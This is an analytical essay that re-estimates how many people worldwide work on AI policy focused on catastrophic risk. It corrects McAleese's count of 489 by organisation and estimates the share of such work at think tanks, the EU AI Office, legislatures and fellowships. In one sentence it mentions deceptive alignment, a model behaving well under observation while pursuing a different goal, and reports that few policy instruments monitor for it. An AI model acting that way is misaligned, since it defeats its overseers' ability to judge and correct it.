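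Readers found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group that McAleese had listed as having ten people, said the true number was about 18. He also argued that the list counts people who work at AI safety organisations, not everyone who works on AI safety. It misses university researchers who don't use the label and many Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed with the main point.

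Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% higher than his current count. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and had also changed how he modelled earlier years, so newly discovered people explained only part of the increase. If the non-technical list is short by the same proportion, its true total would be between about 730 and 980, but nobody has tested this.

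A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre gave the clearest sign of overcounting. The centre studies ethics and the humanities as well as advanced AI, and he thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on subjects relevant to catastrophic risk. He expected the same problem at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese said he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the centre's figure, but the table still lists 25.

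### Two growth rates from the same data

Growth from 100 FTEs in 2022 to 489 in 2025 works out at about 70% a year:

(489 ÷ 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 70%

McAleese's own figure is about 30% a year, from a line he fitted to the period since 2010. The gap comes mostly from how he filled in the earlier years. He gave every organisation its 2025 headcount from the year it opened, as he explained to a reader. He therefore counts 40 people at GovAI from 2018 onwards, although it had only about 20 at the start of 2024. He also counts ten governance staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began.

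The founding dates in his table are enough to reconstruct the totals behind the line:

| Year | FTEs by McAleese's method |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10 |
| 2022 | 294 |
| 2023 | 382 |
| 2024 | 478 |
| 2025 | 489 |

This method gives 294 people in 2022, nearly three times as many as McAleese estimated at the time. His growth figure probably comes from the rise from ten people to 489 in 15 years, which is just under 30% a year. But the first ten people are DeepMind's staff from 2025, and the line leaves out all growth within existing organisations. The line also nearly flattens in 2025, partly because McAleese compiled the list in September and new organisations take time to become visible.

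The method has misled at least one reader, who concluded from the graphs that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety research. McAleese's headline estimates show the opposite, with technical research doubling from 300 to 600 FTEs in three years while non-technical work grew about fivefold.

However, the 70% figure is too high, because McAleese searched more widely in 2025 than in 2022. Comparing the two lists by organisation separates new jobs from old ones that he had missed:

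| Organisations | FTEs in 2022 list | FTEs in 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| 12 on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| 13 that existed by 2022 but appear only in the 2025 list | not listed | 128 |
| 20 that he dates to 2023 or later | did not exist or not yet in this work | 195 |
| Others, not named individually | 10 | not listed |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The 12 organisations on both lists grew by about 30% a year, which matches McAleese's fitted rate only by coincidence. The overall growth rate is harder to estimate because the 13 older organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future Society, had staff before ChatGPT appeared. If all 13 had been at their 2025 size in 2022, the starting total would have been about 204, and growth would be 34% a year. They were probably smaller, so the true rate is between 34% and 70% a year.

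### Reworking the 489

Several entries need to change before the list can serve as a count of posts focused on catastrophic risk. The Leverhulme Centre's figure falls from 25 to about six if its own researcher is right. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, with 15 people each, mainly study how AI affects workers, consumers and public services today, so a strict count would exclude both. A looser count might include a quarter of Ada's staff, or about four people.

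McAleese entered 50 people for the AI Office, which had about 125 at the time. The size of its AI safety unit, A3, is a better measure of focused work, and estimates for 2026 range from 36 to just over 40 people. Using A3's size combines a 2026 figure with entries from 2025, but the error is small.

These changes leave between 426 and 430 people. Further cuts depend on who counts as an AI policy worker. The list includes ten people each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom may lobby for their employers, and none from Anthropic. The 15 people at Open Philanthropy decide which organisations to fund, which affects policy but is not policy work in the sense used here. Epoch AI mostly measures trends in AI, and Pause AI mostly campaigns.

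| Change to McAleese's list | Effect | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting total | | 489 |
| Leverhulme Centre reduced to about 6 | −19 | 470 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now removed | −30 | 440 |
| AI Office reduced to A3 | −14 to −10 | 426 to 430 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed | −20 | 406 to 410 |
| Open Philanthropy removed | −15 | 391 to 395 |
| Epoch AI and Pause AI removed | −40 | 351 to 355 |

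The strictest count is probably too strict, because Epoch writes some of its forecasts for policymakers and some campaigners draft proposals for laws. CSET's count could be lower, since a critic of the 2022 list said that only a few CSET researchers worked on safety. McAleese has since doubled CSET's entry from ten to 20.

### People the list leaves out

The cuts are smaller than some of the gaps in McAleese's count. He lists 25 people at the UK AI Security Institute as non-technical and 50 as technical. That division makes sense for a study of research fields, but a count of policy workers should include all 75, because the institute's technical staff test models for the government, as CAISI's do. Even 75 may be far too low, since the institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer.

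RAND is missing altogether. Its AI centre, CAST, has 75 full-time staff and covers four subjects, three of which involve AI. If ten of the staff work in operations and the rest are spread evenly across the four subjects, about 50 work on AI. Perhaps between half and all of those 50 deal mainly with catastrophic risk, depending on how one classifies work such as protecting data centres from foreign spies.

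The list also omits the Institute for Law and AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has no reliable staff figure. Horizon is absent too, but its fellows at think tanks should appear under their hosts, so only those in government are missing. If a third of the 2026 cohort of 35 went to Congress and federal agencies, as in 2022, and two-thirds of those worked on AI, the list would omit about eight people.

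Adding the UK institute and RAND to the reworked list gives a rough worldwide range:

low: 351 + 50 + 25 = 426

high: 430 + 225 + 50 = 705

The low figure uses the strictest version of McAleese's list, his estimate of 75 people at the UK institute, and half of CAST's AI staff. The high figure includes the companies, the funder and the campaigners, and counts all 250 of the UK institute's employees as focused on catastrophic risk. Most of the difference comes from the UK institute, so a breakdown of its staff by subject would narrow the range more than another search for small non-profits.

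### The share at think tanks

GovAI and CAST have about 90 AI staff between them, and their main donors worry about catastrophic risk. Both also do other work. GovAI studies AI's economic effects, for example, and some of CAST's security research would be useful even if advanced AI posed no risk of disaster. The two organizations add about 45 people to the total if half of their AI staff work on catastrophic risk, and about 81 if nine-tenths do.

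McAleese's list includes 55 people at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, about six of whom count as working on catastrophic risk. Across all five organisations, the total is between 51 and 87 of 145 posts, or 35% to 60%.

These five were easy to count, but they are not a representative sample. CSIS, Brookings, Carnegie and CNAS don't appear to publish headcounts for AI, and much of their AI work concerns defence, trade and competition with China. If think tanks like these employ another 145 people on AI and spend a tenth of that time on catastrophic risk, the low estimate drops to 23%:

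(51 + 14.5) ÷ 290 ≈ 23%

The size of the second group and the share of it working on catastrophic risk, one tenth, are both assumptions. They illustrate how easily a sample of well-known safety organisations could exaggerate that share for think tanks in general.

### The share at the AI Office

According to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, just over 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff, or 29%, work in A3. The lower count of 36 out of 145 gives 25%. Both percentages assume that everyone in A3 focuses on catastrophic risk and that no one elsewhere in the Office works on it.

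Not all of A3's work on systemic risk concerns catastrophic risk. If the unit divided its time equally among the Commission's four systemic risks, and only loss of control and weapons counted as catastrophic, the equivalent of 18 of its 36 people would work on catastrophic risk, or 12% of the Office. This is a conservative estimate, because some cyberattacks could also kill many people, for instance by shutting down hospitals or power grids.

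The high estimate uses a smaller total because it counts only A2 and A3 as AI policy staff. Politis reported 71 people in those two units. If 41 of them were in A3, the share would be 58%. A2's lawyers may also spend part of their week on catastrophic risk, but there is no record of how much.

### The share in legislatures

No legislature covered here is known to have a permanent staff post focused on catastrophic risk. The share of legislative staff counted as working on it therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight other posts are given, and the best evidence for that weight is the work legislative staff produce.

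At TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, one of nine pieces of work on AI (11%) clearly concerned catastrophic risk. Four of the nine were short profiles, which take less time than a full study, so the share of working hours may be closer to 20%. In a small sample from POST, TAB's British counterpart, both AI briefings were about mental healthcare and neither concerned catastrophic risk.

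Congressional and state aides have more varied work, but the same range is plausible for them. The low estimate for legislatures is therefore close to zero, and the high estimate is 20%, based on an aide who spends that share of her AI time on frontier models.

Even 20% would not amount to many people. If every member of Congress had one aide who spent a tenth of her week on AI, those aides and GAO's estimated AI staff would together make up about 69 to 84 FTEs. A fifth of that is 14 to 17 FTEs, fewer than half as many as A3 employs. Committee staff would raise the number, especially on committees working on a frontier-model bill, but no one seems to have counted the committee staff who handle AI.

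### The share among fellows

Fellowships publish their fellows' subjects, but the label "AI" is too broad to show which risks a fellow studies. The nine TechCongress fellows who listed AI in 2026 could be working on deepfakes, chip exports, jobs or loss of control.

Hosts assign fellows their work, so the share of a host's staff working on catastrophic risk is a reasonable guide to the share of its fellows who do. TechCongress fellows work in Congress, which would put their share between zero and 20%. In Horizon's 2022 class, ten fellows went to think tanks and two to Congress, and the estimates for those hosts give a range of 19% to 53% for the twelve. This range excludes the class's three fellows at federal agencies, for which there is no basis for an estimate.

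If two-thirds of Horizon's 35 fellows in 2026 worked on AI, as in its first class, adding TechCongress's nine would give about 32 AI fellows. Between 14% and 44% of them would work on catastrophic risk. The share could be higher because an office that wants a Horizon fellow may already care more about catastrophic risk than a typical office does, or lower because Horizon now places many more people in government than it did in 2022.

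| Employer or route | Low | High | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 23% | 60% | AI staff at general and security think tanks |
| EU AI Office | 12% | 58% | How much of A3's work is catastrophic risk, and which other staff make policy |
| Legislatures | near 0% | 20% | How aides divide their time |
| Placement fellows working on AI | 14% | 44% | What fellows do once they reach their hosts |
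| Federal agencies and national regulators | none | none | No usable staff figures |

Averaging these percentages would be a mistake, because the groups differ in size and the fellows also appear at their hosts. There is no sound basis for a share of the whole workforce either, since nobody has counted everyone who works on AI policy in ministries, regulators and general think tanks. It is possible to work out what share the 426 to 705 focused workers would represent in workforces of different sizes:

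| AI policy workers worldwide | Share if 426 are focused | Share if 705 are focused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 21% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 14% |

A total workforce of 1,000 looks too small. Ten AI policy workers in each of the 50 American states and 27 EU countries would make 770, before adding the people in the focused count. If hardly any of the 770 worked on catastrophic risk, the share of the workforce working on it would be between 36% and 48%. Adding the British and Chinese governments, federal agencies and the large general think tanks would lower the share further. It is probably below half, and could easily be below a fifth.

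### What publications and laws cover

Publications are some evidence of how an organisation spends its time. In 2025, GovAI counted risk management at frontier developers among its main workstreams, and its researchers designed frameworks for outside reviews of developers' compliance with their obligations. This is consistent with a high share of its posts being focused on catastrophic risk, though GovAI also works on jobs and the economy, so not all of its staff can be counted. Counting publications by subject across all the large think tanks would be a better test, although it would miss private briefings and give a two-page comment the same weight as a year's research.

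Laws and bills can be used to check the estimate for legislatures. CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, regulations and standards. Researchers from MIT and CSET used language models to identify the risks covered in more than 950 AGORA documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. They first compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* extends the work to more than 1,000 documents, using a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026.

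The documents most often cover risks such as security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. "Governance failure" also ranks near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the models applied this category incorrectly. The documents least often cover AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The subjects closest to catastrophic risk, such as weapons of mass harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals, are in neither group.

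American lawmakers wrote most of these documents, which do cover catastrophic risk, though it is not among their most common subjects. This is consistent with a share between zero and 20% but doesn't narrow the range. The archive consists mostly of federal proposals in English, and the models tended to count a document as covering a risk when it merely used the language of governance. The published ranking gives no percentages. A bill that mentions biological weapons in one clause may count as covering them, even if the aide who drafted it spent the rest of her time on privacy.

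*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller review with bleaker findings, compared 21 AI policy instruments with a list of risks. It found that in nearly nine of ten pairings of instrument and risk, the instrument either did not address the risk or used language with no practical force. Hardly any instruments dealt with crisis coordination or with monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing a different goal. Coverage was concentrated in areas where institutions already had the means to act.

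Think-tank researchers may spend years on proposals that no legislature adopts, and they are as much a part of the workforce as those whose ideas become law. A gap in the law therefore doesn't prove that nobody is working on the subject. The two reviews support a low figure for legislatures but are consistent with a much higher one for think tanks.

McAleese also found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, a nearly sevenfold increase that was faster than the growth in his headcount. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and someone who studies biased hiring software can use the same label as someone who studies loss of control. The increase is better evidence that AI governance has become a popular field than that posts focused on catastrophic risk have multiplied.

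### Growth in focused posts since 2025

No newer count of the policy workforce has appeared in 2026. The closest is Olson's (2026) suggestion, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the safety staff at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She called this estimate rough, and it covers people who try to make the companies' own models safe, most of whom fall outside the AI policy workforce. So it can't replace McAleese's 489 or show how much that number has changed.

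Staffing changes at individual employers give some idea of the trend. GovAI took on 11 new research scholars during the period its 2025 report covers, but the number of scholars it supported rose by only one, so most of them replaced people who had left or moved into other roles. The promotions from scholar to research fellow are a clearer gain, because they gave people on temporary contracts longer-term jobs.

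New public bodies have probably added more jobs focused on catastrophic risk since 2022 than any think tank. McAleese's non-technical list includes 85 people at the AI Office, the UK institute and CAISI, none of which existed in 2022. Replacing the AI Office's 50 with A3's 36 and adding the UK institute's technical staff raises the total to at least 121, and using the institute's own headcount would raise it to about 300. These jobs depend on governments rather than private donors, which protects them from a change in one foundation's priorities but exposes them to budget cuts and elections.

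In 2027, the AI Office's planned recruitment could add to the number of people working on catastrophic risk. If the office fills all 40 posts and gives half to unit A3, the unit will gain 20 people, about 5% of the strictest worldwide estimate of 426.
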